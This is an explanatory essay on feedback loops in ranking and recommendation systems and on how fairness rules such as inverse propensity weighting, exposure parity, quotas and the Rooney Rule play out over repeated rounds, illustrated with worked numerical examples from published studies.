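In the simplest feedback loop, an item's true relevance stays the same and only the platform's estimate of it changes. Few viewers see an item that starts low in the list, so it gets few clicks. The platform retrains on those clicks and lowers its estimate, which moves the item further down the next list, where even fewer people see it.

The cause is selection bias. A platform learns about an item only from the viewers who looked at it. When a viewer doesn't click, the platform can't tell whether the viewer rejected the item or never got that far down the list. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a news site that ranks 20 articles by how many people have read each one that day. The first visitor gets a random order and happens to read the third article. The second visitor finds that article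 at the top, where it is likely to be read again. The counts never come to reflect how many visitors wanted to read each article, no matter how many people visit.

Large platforms also train their rankers on data from their own past lists. According to *Breaking the Loop* (2026), the ranker behind the YouTube Music home page trains continuously on the past four weeks of logged impressions and engagement. The log contains no evidence about a song that appeared on nobody's page in those weeks, although the ranker also learns from a larger model's predictions.

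There is little field evidence on this loop. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers and found very few studies with real users. In one field test they cite, recommendations at a North American retailer raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, so overall sales became less diverse. They also point out that some products are popular because they are better or cheaper. Skewed clicks are therefore weak evidence of a loop unless we know how good the items are.

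### Two equally good items

Suppose items X and Y each appeal to half of viewers, and 200 people see the list in every round. Everyone looks at first place and 63 percent look at second place, as in the usual position weights. The platform ranks by total clicks, and a coin toss puts X first at the start. On average, X then gets 100 clicks in the first round and Y gets only 63, so X stays first and the same happens in every later round.

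| Rounds so far | Clicks on X | Clicks on Y | Clicks on Y, each divided by 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 126 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 315 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 631 | 1,000 |

If the platform divides clicks by the number of viewers, it correctly estimates X's relevance at 0.50 but wrongly estimates Y's at 0.32. Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty around Y's estimate without correcting the error.

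Y would stay below X even if it were somewhat better. Only 63 percent of viewers see Y, so it would have to appeal to more than 79 percent of those who see it to overtake X. An item in sixth place, which 36 percent of viewers see, would need 2.8 times the appeal of the top item.

The last column of the table shows the standard correction, inverse propensity weighting. The platform divides each click by the probability that the viewer looked at that place in the list. A click in second place then counts as 1.58 clicks, to make up for the viewers who would have clicked if they had looked. If $c_t(d)$ is 1 when viewer $t$ clicks on item $d$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_t(d)$ is the probability that the viewer looks at it, the estimate after $\tau$ viewers is

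$$\hat R(d) = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\frac{c_t(d)}{p_t(d)} .$$

A viewer who would like the item clicks on it with probability $p_t(d)$, and that click counts for $1/p_t(d)$, so the viewer contributes 1 on average. A viewer who wouldn't like it contributes 0. The expected average over all viewers is therefore the true share who would like the item, whatever order the platform used, even one based on earlier clicks.

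With this correction, the platform estimates the relevance of both X and Y at 0.50 and has no lasting reason to prefer X. If Y appealed to 55 percent of viewers, its 69 clicks in the first round would count as 110, and Y would move to first place in the second round.

Morik and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with 30 news articles. The error in relevance estimates based on raw clicks stayed at about 0.25, while the error in corrected estimates approached zero. They also gave right-leaning articles a head start by sending only right-leaning readers at first, followed by an equal number of left-leaning readers and then a balanced mix. After 3,000 readers, the head start had affected ranking by raw clicks the most. Ranking by corrected clicks was equally unfair with or without the head start. Some unfairness remained because ranking by accurate scores can still turn a small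 gap in relevance into a large gap in exposure.

### Where the correction fails

The correction can't help an item that nobody could have seen, because its clicks and its viewing probability are both zero, and zero divided by zero gives no estimate. If the platform then scores the item zero, it stays hidden however good it is. This is common on platforms with millions of items, where most never enter a given user's candidate set. Morik and colleagues suggest occasionally promoting items at random, so that each has some chance of being found.

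The estimates also become imprecise when the probability $p$ that a viewer looks at an item is very small. For an item with relevance $r$, each viewer's contribution to the estimate has a variance of $r/p - r^2$. If half of all viewers like the item, the variance is 0.25 in first place, where every viewer looks, and 9.75 in a place where only one in twenty does. The platform would need 39 times as many viewers to get an equally precise estimate there. The estimates are right on average but least reliable for the providers who get the least exposure.

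The platform also has to know the viewing probabilities. If only half of viewers look at second place but the platform assumes 63 percent, Y's 50 clicks count as 79 and Y stays behind. Platforms can measure these probabilities by swapping items between places and comparing the clicks. The method also assumes that people who see an item are equally likely to click on it wherever it is ranked. If they trust an item more because it is ranked first, X keeps an advantage that the correction doesn't remove.

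### How merit-proportional exposure can preserve an early error

To apply merit-proportional exposure, a platform has to use estimated relevance. Suppose it takes those estimates from the raw clicks of the latest round, which are roughly true relevance times exposure. Let $u$ be true relevance, $e$ this round's exposure and $e'$ the next round's. Then

$$\frac{e_A'}{e_B'} = \frac{u_A}{u_B}\cdot\frac{e_A}{e_B} .$$

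If the groups are equally relevant, the next ratio of exposures equals the current one, so any ratio stays the same, even one that began with a coin toss. With X and Y, the rule gives X 1.59 times as much exposure as Y because X received 1.59 times as many clicks, so X stays in first place for every viewer. As with amortized fairness, an audit based on the same estimates would find no violation.

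The equation has a worse consequence when the groups differ slightly. In the job applicant example, the three men are on average about 4 percent more relevant than the three women. If both groups started with equal exposure, the men's advantage would grow by about 4 percent per round instead of stopping at 4 percent. After roughly 15 rounds, men would hold the top three places for every viewer, which is the order the rule was supposed to correct.

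Exposure parity avoids this because it does not use the estimates. If X and Y each come first for half of the viewers, each gets an expected 82 clicks per round. X keeps its early lead of 37 clicks, but after ten such rounds the totals are 916 and 879, a difference of 4 percent instead of 59. Utility parity acts faster. It puts Y first for everyone in the second round because Y's estimate is low, and both items then have 163 clicks.

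Exposure parity offers only partial protection. It equalizes only group averages, so a candidate whose own score is too low stays near the bottom of her group. It also does nothing for items outside the candidate set. If the platform drops the rule after ten rounds and goes back to ranking by raw clicks, X is still ahead and the loop starts again.

When groups differ widely in relevance, exposure parity makes rankings less useful to users. It therefore seems better to keep exposure proportional to merit and correct the relevance estimates, as Morik and colleagues do in their controller, FairCo.

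### Exploring on behalf of the worst-off provider

Max-min fairness measures how well a platform treats its worst-off provider. In *LTP-MMF*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024) divide each provider's accumulated exposure by a quota based on the size of its catalogue, and try to raise the lowest ratio without losing many clicks. They first simulated 512 users and a model that always found the best trade-off between predicted clicks and max-min fairness. Unfairness still grew over repeated interactions, and shorter lists made it worse. The model treated items it hadn't shown as unwanted, so its own lists distorted the estimates it used to optimize.

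The LTP-MMF method starts from a predicted click rate for each user and item, then subtracts a penalty that rises when a provider has had a lot of exposure and falls when it has had little. It also adds an exploration term, called an upper confidence bound, which reflects how far the true click rate might plausibly lie above the prediction. This term is large for items with little feedback, so the platform shows them, and it shrinks as evidence comes in. The platform serves a batch of users this way before retraining. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, the method can bring in items that no one has seen yet.

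The most informative comparison is with P-MMF, an earlier method that supplies LTP-MMF's fairness penalty but has no exploration term. These are the results for lists of five items:

| Dataset | Click rate, P-MMF | Click rate, LTP-MMF | Worst-off provider, P-MMF | Worst-off provider, LTP-MMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.386 |
| Amazon-Beauty | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.452 | 0.468 |
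| Amazon-Baby | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.534 |
| Steam | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.547 | 0.603 |

On Yelp, the worst-off provider rose from 23 to 39 percent of its quota, and users clicked more as well. On Amazon-Baby, almost nothing changed. Xu and colleagues also report a combined score, the click rate plus half the worst-off provider's result. On that score, LTP-MMF beat the best competing method by an average of 5.5 percent for lists of five, 2.7 percent for lists of ten and 1.8 percent for lists of twenty. Exploration probably matters more for short lists because they leave more items unseen. Most of the 5.5 percent comes from Yelp, where the gain was 13.5 percent. With lists of twenty on Yelp, LTP-MMF still improved the combined score, but the worst-off provider did worse than under P-MMF (0.327 against 0.390).

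On Steam, LTP-MMF performed worse with the exploration term than without it for the first 25 interactions, then better on both clicks and fairness. A short trial could therefore lead a platform to reject a method that would do better over time. Too much exploration also hurt long-run results. The click rates came from a model fitted to past behavior, so it is uncertain how patient real users would be.

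### The order in which users discover creators

The way a platform explores can matter as much as the amount of exploration. *Individual Fairness for Social Media Influencers* (Ionescu, Pagan and Hannák, 2023) models a platform where all users agree on which creators are better. In each round, the platform shows each user one creator, and the user follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. An outcome is fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator ends up among the three most followed. No two creators in the model are equally good, but because only the order of quality matters, the results also apply to creators who are almost equally good.

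Suppose the platform recommends only the creator with the most followers. Nobody has any followers at first, so the first round is random, and in the second round everyone sees the creator who gained the most by chance. With many users, the process ends after fewer than two rounds on average. The best of $n$ creators finishes first with probability $1/n$, and the whole order is correct with probability $1/n!$. For five creators, these probabilities are 20 percent and less than 1 percent.

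The expected numbers of followers are nevertheless in the right order, because users ignore a mediocre leader if they already follow someone better. An average over many simulated platforms would look fair even though almost every platform was unfair to somebody. Random recommendations, or recommendations weighted by popularity, eventually lead every user to the best creator, but they take much longer and don't guarantee a fair place to creators in the middle.

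In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) explain that a user who has already found the best creator will never follow the second-best, so the second-best gains from an appearance only if it comes early enough. They propose dividing users into equal groups, one for every ordered pair of creators, and showing each group its pair in the first two rounds.

With three creators and six users, each user sees one of the ordered pairs 1–2, 2–1, 1–3, 3–1, 2–3 and 3–2. Each creator gains two followers in the first round. In the second, creator 1 gains two more and creator 2 gains one, for totals of 4, 3 and 2. If the platform replaces 2–1 with a second 1–2, and 1–3 with a second 3–1, each creator still appears four times, but the totals become 4, 2 and 3. The third-best creator overtakes the second-best because two of creator 2's four appearances are now to users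 who already follow creator 1.

In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, Jaoua and colleagues found that starting with ordered pairs gave each creator a fair place in at least 80 percent of runs. Without that start, the worst-placed creator got a fair place in 57 percent of runs under popularity-based recommendations and 58 percent under random ones. Starting with ordered pairs didn't reduce user satisfaction, but it requires more users when their judgments are noisy. By the paper's formula, if users judge correctly 90 percent of the time, each ordered pair needs about 22 users for a 95 percent chance that the better creator comes out ahead. If they judge correctly 70 percent of the time, each pair needs about 266 users, or 2.6 million in total for 100 creators.

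The advantage also depends on timing. When Jaoua and colleagues started the simulation from real viewing histories of 100 film noir titles on MovieLens, a film-rating site, the advantage had disappeared by the time the platform had accumulated about 5 percent of its data. Some unfair states are permanent in this model. For example, if everyone already follows the best and third-best creators, no recommendation will gain the second-best any followers. Real users are less strict and don't all share the same taste, so these states may be less permanent in practice, but the case for exploring early seems strong.

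### When re-ranking improves what the model learns

Without intervention, recommenders often increasingly disadvantage smaller groups. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated repeated music recommendations. Most models reduced the share of local artists, especially for users in less represented countries such as Finland. In the simulation in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), the feedback loop moved women, the smaller group of users, further from their initial preferences than it moved men.

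The same loop can also work for fairness, since a model that retrains on fairer lists may start to produce them. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, who agreed that platforms should promote music by women, and then studied a standard recommender trained on listening data from Last.fm. Women made up 25 percent of the recommended artists, almost exactly their share of users' past listening. But the first woman appeared at position 7.8 on average, compared with 1.6 for the first man.

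The researchers moved every male artist down a fixed number of places, assumed users played all of the top ten artists, retrained the model, and repeated this 20 times. Moving men down 7 places raised women's share of recommendations to almost 2 percentage points above their original share of listening, and lowered a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 4.9 percent. Moving them down 20 places raised the share by more than 6 points and lowered accuracy by 15 percent. Over time, the re-ranking step had to move fewer artists because the retrained model was already recommending more women before re-ranking. A correction that requires many changes in the first round may therefore require fewer later.

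Two follow-up studies are less encouraging. In *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2023), Bauer and Ferraro compared several strategies over 20 rounds and concluded that none had broken the loop in exposure. Women's exposure was higher than without intervention but stayed flat. In *It's Not You, It's Me* (2024), Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer varied how simulated users choose, including users with a 10 percent bias toward men. The re-ranking method mattered more than the users' behavior, and again little changed over five rounds. FA\*IR, with a target of 50 percent, improved exposure least, and moving the highest-ranked woman to first place improved it more.

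These flat results contradict the earlier finding less directly than they seem to, because both follow-ups measured the final list, after re-ranking. A strategy that alternates women and men produces a 50 percent share in every round, whether or not the underlying model has learned anything. The falling number of moves in the 2021 simulation is better evidence of learning, but the simulation assumes that users play everything the platform recommends. Real listeners skip tracks, which would weaken the effect.

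Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer cite some supporting evidence from a field study at Spotify, where recommending more tracks by women led to a continuing increase in how often users chose such tracks on their own. This suggests that the listeners' tastes had changed, in which case the platform no longer has a fixed relevance to estimate.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate users whose interest in an item typically grows when they click on it and weakens when they see it without clicking. They call a loop degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started, and prove that this happens under mild conditions when the platform keeps showing the same item. Accurate estimates did not prevent this in the simulations, where a system that knew users' interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than systems that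 had to learn by exploring, and random recommendations were slowest. But exploration can also speed up the process by uncovering the items that reinforce themselves most. To prevent degeneracy, a platform would have to limit how often each user sees any one item, which requires a supply of new items that keeps pace with the number of recommendations.

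## When selection into the top k changes later qualifications

Getting a job can make a candidate better qualified, whereas being ranked first doesn't make a news article better. A borrower who repays a loan ends up with a higher credit score, but one who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused. The prospect of selection also influences how much people study or train. A group-fair top-k rule, which reserves some of the first k places for each group, can therefore change how qualified the groups are at the next selection.

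### The outcome curve

Suppose an employer hires 20 people from 70 applicants in group A and 30 in group B. A proportional rule requires six from group B. Suppose also that a job raises a person's score by 1 if they succeed and lowers it by 2 if they fail, and that the scores of everyone else stay the same. For someone whose chance of success is $p$, the expected change is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2,$$

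so the job helps on average only if $p$ is greater than two thirds. If the sixth member of group B has a 0.75 chance of success, the expected change is +0.25. If the chance is 0.60, the expected change is −0.20. The rule requires six places in both cases.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) extends this reasoning from one person to a whole group. Its outcome curve plots the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that an institution selects. The institution selects the highest scorers first, so each additional person has a lower chance of success than the one before. The slope of the curve is the expected change in score for the last person selected. The curve therefore rises while that change is positive, peaks where it is zero, and then falls.

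Suppose the best applicant in group B has a 0.90 chance of success, the next has 0.84, and so on in steps of 0.06. The table shows the total expected changes. Dividing these totals by 30 gives the height of the outcome curve.

| Members of B hired | Chance of success of the last one | Expected change for the last one | Total expected change for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | +0.52 | +1.22 |
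| 4 | 0.72 | +0.16 | +1.72 |
| 6 | 0.60 | −0.20 | +1.50 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.38 | +1.12 |
| 8 | 0.48 | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 9 | 0.42 | −0.74 | −0.18 |

If the employer would hire two members of group B without any rule, hiring three to six improves the group's result. With seven or eight, the group still gains, but less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. With nine, the group's average score declines, which they call active harm. Stagnation, where the average stays the same, lies between eight and nine. The proportional rule, which hires six, does well here, although hiring four would do better. The fifth and sixth people hired lose on average, which the group average doesn't show.

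Liu and colleagues compare three banks. One only maximizes profit, one must also lend to both groups at equal rates, and one must also lend at equal rates to the people in each group who would repay. They prove that either fairness rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Profit maximization can't cause a decline, provided that the bank never finds a loan profitable if the borrower can expect to lose from it. Equal lending rates can cause a decline when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then chooses a common rate that suits the larger group.

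They also applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150, the same ratio as in the hiring example. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of black borrowers. When it cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the policies lowered the average. The score distributions and repayment rates came from real data, but the score changes were assumed, so the simulation doesn't show what happened to actual borrowers.

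The result also depends on whether the scores are accurate. Suppose the system underestimates group B and records a 0.60 chance for a person whose true chance is 0.75. The sixth place then brings an expected gain of 0.25 instead of a loss of 0.20. Liu and colleagues show more generally that underestimating a group widens the range of conditions in which fairness rules help it.

### From a threshold to a fixed number of places

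Strictly, these results concern threshold decisions, in which a bank lends to everyone whose score is high enough and can make as many loans as it likes. They carry over to a top-k list because a quota also works as a threshold within each group. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) defines a university quota this way, with a separate cutoff for each group. In the hiring example, the proportional rule selects 14 of 70 candidates from one group and 6 of 30 from the other. That is 20 percent of each, so the rule is equivalent to equal lending rates. Weaker top-k rules sit further to the left on the curve. At a 10 percent significance level, and before the correction for repeated tests, FA\*IR would accept a top 20 with as few as three members of group B. This would give the group a total of +1.56, slightly more than under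 the proportional rule.

The main difference is that a list has a fixed number of places, so admitting one candidate can mean rejecting another, as Mathioudakis and colleagues note of universities. Raising group B from two places to six takes four places from group A. If scores predict success equally well in both groups, each of the four people who lose their places has at least a 0.78 chance of success, since they ranked above the third member of group B. With a chance of 0.80 each, they would have gained 1.60 in total, while group B gains only 0.28. The average score ends up about 0.009 higher in group B and 0.023 lower in group A than without the rule. The gap between the groups narrows, with about 70 percent of the change coming from group A's loss.

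Unlike a borrower's approval under a fixed threshold, a candidate's place on a list also depends on how rivals score. If everyone improves by the same amount, nobody moves up. The outcome curve covers a single round, and Liu and colleagues expect that economic conditions may matter more than the selection policy over longer periods. We can't find the long-run result of a quota by reusing the same curve each year, because the scores and cutoffs will have changed.

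With only six people hired, the group can lose overall in a single round even though its expected total change is +1.50. The total change is 6 if everyone succeeds and falls by 3 with each failure, so three or more failures cause a loss. With the chances in the table, and if one person's success doesn't affect another's, this happens in about 16 percent of rounds. An employer who judges the rule by one round could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

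A place near the top of a list often gives a person only a chance of being hired. If employers hire one in four of the people they see, and the scores of those they don't hire stay the same, every expected change in score shrinks to a quarter of its size and the break-even point stays at two thirds. The changes shrink further for group B if employers hire its members less often.

The curve turns down only if selection can harm people. In the college admission model by Pokharel and colleagues, where a proportional rule was enough, admission improves everyone's prospects, so the curve never turns down. The effect of a quota therefore depends on whether selection helps or harms the last person selected. Training places are probably closer to the admission model, and loans are closer to the credit model.

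### How a quota changes effort

So far, people's chances of success have been given. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, consider what happens when people choose whether to become qualified. In their model, workers from two equally able groups decide whether to pay for training. Employers can't see who has trained, but they see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and then decide whom to assign to a better job. If that job is worth $\omega$ to the worker, the benefit of training is

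$$\omega\,\big[\Pr(\text{selected}\mid\text{qualified}) - \Pr(\text{selected}\mid\text{unqualified})\big].$$

The benefit of training is zero if employers select nobody or everybody, and highest at some standard in between. A quota that lowers the standard for group B can therefore strengthen or weaken the group's reason to train, depending on whether its standard started above or below that level.

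Employers' beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If employers think few members of group B are qualified, they set a higher standard for the group. When this makes training less worthwhile, fewer members train, and the employers turn out to be right. No single employer can break the pattern, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

The following numbers satisfy the conditions that Coate and Loury give for a quota to backfire. Qualified workers pass the test 70 percent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unqualified workers get an unclear result 20 percent of the time and otherwise fail. The better job is worth 0.9 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. An employer gains a third as much from assigning a qualified worker to the better job as it loses from assigning an unqualified one.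 Group B makes up 5 percent of workers.

With these payoffs, employers accept unclear results only from a group in which more than two thirds of workers are qualified. They accept unclear results from group A, so the benefit of training is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 and 72 percent of the group trains. They reject unclear results from group B, so the benefit is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 63 percent trains. Employers are therefore correct to believe that group A is above the two-thirds threshold and group B is below it, although the groups are equally able.

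Now suppose a law requires employers to assign both groups to the better job at equal rates. Because group B is small, employers can comply at the lowest cost by leaving group A's assignments unchanged and promoting some members of group B who failed the test. Training then becomes less worthwhile for group B, so fewer members train, and employers have to promote even more who failed. The share of group B that trains falls from 63 percent to 54, 44 and 36 percent in successive rounds, and settles at 28 percent.

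| | Group A | Group B before the rule | Group B under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 72% | 63% | 28% |
| Share who get the better job | 78% | 44% | 78% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. An audit of assignments would show equality, even though the gap in qualifications has grown from 9 percentage points to 44. The rule also allows an outcome in which 72 percent of both groups train, but it's unstable because a small drop in employers' opinion of group B starts the decline again. If the government withdraws the rule, employers go back to rejecting unclear results from group B, and the group returns to a state where 63 percent train and 44 percent get the better job.

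In some cases of the same model, a quota is guaranteed to eliminate the stereotype. This happens if a stricter standard always lowers the share of workers who get the better job, even after allowing for its effect on training. Equal assignment rates then require equal standards, which lead to equal training. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect this result when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when the average worker finds training a poor investment even under the best incentives. They warn that the groups could become equal because employers think less of group A, which might leave both groups worse off.

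The patronizing outcome also seems less likely on a short list. In the example above, employers had to put 78 percent of group B into the better job, so they ran out of qualified people. A proportional top-20 rule selects only 20 percent. With the same test, 20 percent of a group would get unclear results even if nobody in it had trained, so employers would never need to select anyone who had failed. If the employer fills the reserved places with the people who have the best test results, the same payoffs lead about 42 percent of each group to train, whatever employers believed at the start. Members of group B still compete with one another for the six places. The risk is greater where a quota covers most of a group, or where very few of its members are qualified.

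Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for getting better jobs is more reliable than requiring employers to promote them. In the example, a subsidy that raised the value of the better job for group B from 0.90 to 0.96 would lead 67.2 percent of the group to train, just over the two thirds that employers require before they accept unclear results. Employers would then start accepting those results, and training would rise further. After the subsidy ended, 72 percent of group B would still train, the same as in group A.

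### A temporary rule at the point of entry

A temporary measure can have a lasting effect only if it changes how the system works or if the system has several steady states. The qualification model by Zhang, Tu and colleagues can have several, and a large enough intervention may then move a group from a worse steady state to a better one.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, propose an intervention of this kind. In their model, a temporary labor market admits a fixed share of all workers, and each group must receive places in proportion to its size, which is the same as a proportional top-k rule. The admitted workers later move to a permanent market, where employers hire anyone with a good enough record of past work, without any quota.

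The model links one generation to the next through a group's reputation, which is the share of its members who have recently done good work. A better reputation makes education easier to get for the group's next generation, perhaps through better schools or contacts. Without a quota, this feedback keeps a disadvantaged group behind. A quota lets in enough members to improve the group's reputation, so more of the next generation can get training, and the quota gradually changes fewer decisions. Hu and Chen prove that under the entry rule there is a single stable steady state, in which both groups have the same reputation. Employers would then choose the groups in equal proportions even if they weren't required to.

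This differs from the patronizing outcome for two main reasons. Employers in this model can see how much each worker has invested in training, so members of group B must still train to meet the lower standard. Workers also have to perform well to keep a skilled job. On a platform, an entry quota is therefore more likely to work if the first job produces a record that later employers can see and use.

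Hu and Chen also prove that the fair steady state leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than hiring without a quota, but only while demand for skilled workers is unmet. If skilled jobs are limited, additional good workers lower wages or take places from others. The proof also assumes that ability is distributed equally in both groups and that the quota stays in force while the groups' reputations converge, so it does not support ending a quota on a date chosen in advance.

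Laboratory evidence suggests that the effects of temporary measures may not last. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) created small labor markets in which firms came to discriminate against one group of workers, then paid firms a subsidy for hiring from that group. Subsidies of different sizes and durations almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but few positive effects remained after the subsidies ended. The experiment tested subsidies rather than an entry quota, so it doesn't refute Hu and Chen, but it shows that a period of equal hiring may not be enough by itself to keep discrimination from returning.

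### Repeated selection and evaluators' bias

The strongest argument for using top-k rules over time is that they could change how evaluators judge candidates. An evaluator who never selects anyone from a group can't learn how well its members would have done. The Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League introduced in 2003 for hiring head coaches, requires at least one candidate from an underrepresented group on each shortlist. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the rule also makes evaluators less biased.

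In their model, a panel repeatedly chooses k people from n candidates. Both groups have the same distribution of true value, but the panel sees the value of each underrepresented candidate multiplied by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias. The factor varies from round to round around an average of $a/(a+b)$, where $b$ stays fixed. After each round, the panel learns the total true value $U$ of the people it chose, compares it with the total $\tilde U$ it had expected, and updates

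$$a' = a\,\frac{U}{\tilde U}.$$

Suppose $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, so the average factor is 0.67. The panel chooses four people. Three are worth 95 each, and the fourth, from the underrepresented group, is worth 90 but appears to be worth 60. The panel expected a total of 345 and got 375, so $a$ rises to 4.35 and the average factor to 0.68. If the panel had chosen nobody from the underrepresented group, the expected and actual totals would have been equal and it would have learned nothing.

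Celis and colleagues prove that if the rule requires at least $\ell$ underrepresented candidates, who make up a share $\rho$ of the pool, then after $t$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta_t] \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\beta_1]}{1 + C_1\,t\rho/(k-\ell+1)}\right)\left(1 - e^{-t\rho/16}\right),$$

where $C_1$ is a constant that depends on the panel's starting bias. The total number of candidates doesn't appear, so the guarantee is as strong for a pool of 10,000 as for a pool of 100. Without the rule, if true values are spread evenly and the pool is large enough, the average factor can rise by at most a constant times $t \ln n / (n(1-\rho))$. This limit is 50 times lower for 10,000 candidates than for 100, because a biased panel with a large pool can nearly always fill its list from the other group. Given unlimited time, the panel loses its bias either way, but without the rule this could take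 far too long to matter.

The model assumes that the factor can't exceed 1, so underrepresented candidates never do worse than the panel expected, and bias can only fall. The theorem therefore describes how fast the panel learns, but it can't be used to rebut critics who fear that a quota will bring in weaker candidates and reinforce prejudice. The critics would be right in Coate and Loury's patronizing outcome, where the rule lowers the group's actual qualifications.

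Celis and colleagues also ran an experiment with 76 online participants. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw 100 colored tiles with numbers on them and chose ten, earning a bonus based on the tiles' true values. Half the tiles were blue, and their displayed numbers were on average two thirds of their true values. The participants weren't told this, but after every round they saw the true values of the tiles they had chosen. The researchers required 39 participants to choose at least one blue tile in each round and let the other 37 choose any ten.

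Over the last 15 rounds, participants under the rule chose 4.0 blue tiles on average and the others chose 2.5, while the best strategy was to choose about five. Excluding the one required tile, the first group still chose more (3.0 against 2.5), so the rule seems to have led people to choose blue tiles they were free to ignore.

But these participants didn't choose better overall. They obtained 87 percent of the best strategy's value, compared with 89 percent for the others. If they had fully learned how much the display undervalued blue tiles, they should have done better. So the experiment is clearer evidence that the rule changed people's choices than that it improved their judgment. Also, the bias was in the displayed numbers, and correcting a misleading number is probably easier than giving up a prejudice about people. Celis and colleagues acknowledge this difference and don't expect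 the rule to work on panels that are openly biased or that interview the required candidate only for show.

For a platform, reserved places can serve the same purpose as exploration, as long as the employer seriously considers the candidates and the system learns from how they perform.

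## When recommendations create links: what exposure parity does to network size

On a social network, a recommendation can create a link, which makes both people more likely to appear in later recommendations. Many sites have a "people you may know" list that ranks members the viewer hasn't connected with yet. When the viewer connects with someone from the list, both people's networks grow, but exposure parity and utility parity only govern who appears in the list.

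Akpinar and colleagues simulated such a site to find out whether either rule brings the network sizes of two groups together.

### The simulated network

The site has 1,000 members, 650 in a majority group and 350 in a minority group. At the start, the chance of a link is 4 percent between two majority members, 3.2 percent between two minority members and 2.3 percent between members of different groups. A majority member therefore starts with about 34 connections and a minority member with about 26, a difference of 30 percent in the majority's favor.

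Members return to the site after a random waiting time, which tends to be shorter for those with larger networks. When a member returns, the platform scores everyone they aren't connected to. Larger networks, more shared contacts and greater similarity all raise the score. The formula doesn't include group membership, but membership affects scores indirectly. At the start, two majority members share 1.22 contacts on average, compared with 0.70 for two minority members. Members of the same group also tend to be somewhat more similar to each other.

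The platform then solves the linear program for this one viewer, with or without a fairness constraint, and shows the top 20 people. The viewer connects with everyone whose connection probability is above one half after a discount for position in the list. Akpinar and colleagues ran this for 2,500 steps and repeated the simulation ten times. Within each repetition, all the rules started from the same members and links.

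The same formula scores people and determines whether they connect, so the platform's estimates aren't biased. The corrections for skewed clicks would therefore not help here.

### Equal exposure and a growing gap

Without a fairness rule, the majority received 75.5 percent of the exposure, and its lead in average network size grew from 30 to 60 percent. Within the majority, the members who gained more than the group's average were mostly those who already had large networks.

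Exposure parity reduced the majority's share of exposure to 66.3 percent, close to its 65 percent share of the population, so an audit of the lists would have found almost nothing wrong. But the gap in network size still grew, though more slowly. By the end, the rule had given minority members an average of 2.1 extra connections, with a median gain of one.

One reason is that members of this site never lose a connection and each connection makes further ones more likely, so equal exposure widens an existing gap, as the general test predicts. Another is that majority members had higher connection probabilities.

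Utility parity corrects for these higher probabilities, and it worked as intended for the people being recommended. Majority members made up 65.4 percent of the people whom viewers connected with, almost exactly their population share. Minority members ended with 2.6 more connections on average than without a rule. But majority members still made up 68.7 percent of the total when both the viewer and the recommended person in each new link are counted, and the gap between the groups kept growing.

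The difference between 65.4 and 68.7 percent comes from the viewers. Each new link connects one viewer with one recommended member, so the majority must have made up about 72 percent of the viewers in these links. Per person, majority members made nearly 40 percent more connections as viewers than minority members did.

The reported figures don't fit together perfectly. By the starting probabilities, the majority initially held about 70.7 percent of link ends. If it then received 68.7 percent of the new ones, the absolute gap between the groups should have grown while the ratio fell slightly. But Akpinar and colleagues report that the majority's share of all link ends rose. The 68.7 percent is an average over steps, so both can be true if the steps that created the most links favored the majority most. Still, the case against utility parity is clearer for the gap than for the ratio.

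### Why viewers matter

In the simulation, viewers with large networks have three advantages. They see recommendations more often, they are more likely to connect with any given person in a list, and they tend to have more contacts in common with the people they see. A rule that applies within each list can't affect how many lists a group sees or how many connections a viewer makes from one list.

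This can be put in a simple equation. Let $r$ be the minority's share of the population, $v$ its share of the connections made as viewers, and $w$ its share of the connections received through being recommended. The minority's share of new link ends is then $(v+w)/2$. For this to equal $r$, the minority has to receive

$$w = 2r - v .$$

With $r = 0.35$ and $v = 0.28$, as in the simulation under utility parity, $w$ would have to be 0.42, but the target under utility parity is 0.35. To reach equality through the lists alone, the platform would have to favor minority members well beyond what either rule requires. It could also act on the viewers' side, for example by prompting less active members to look at recommendations.

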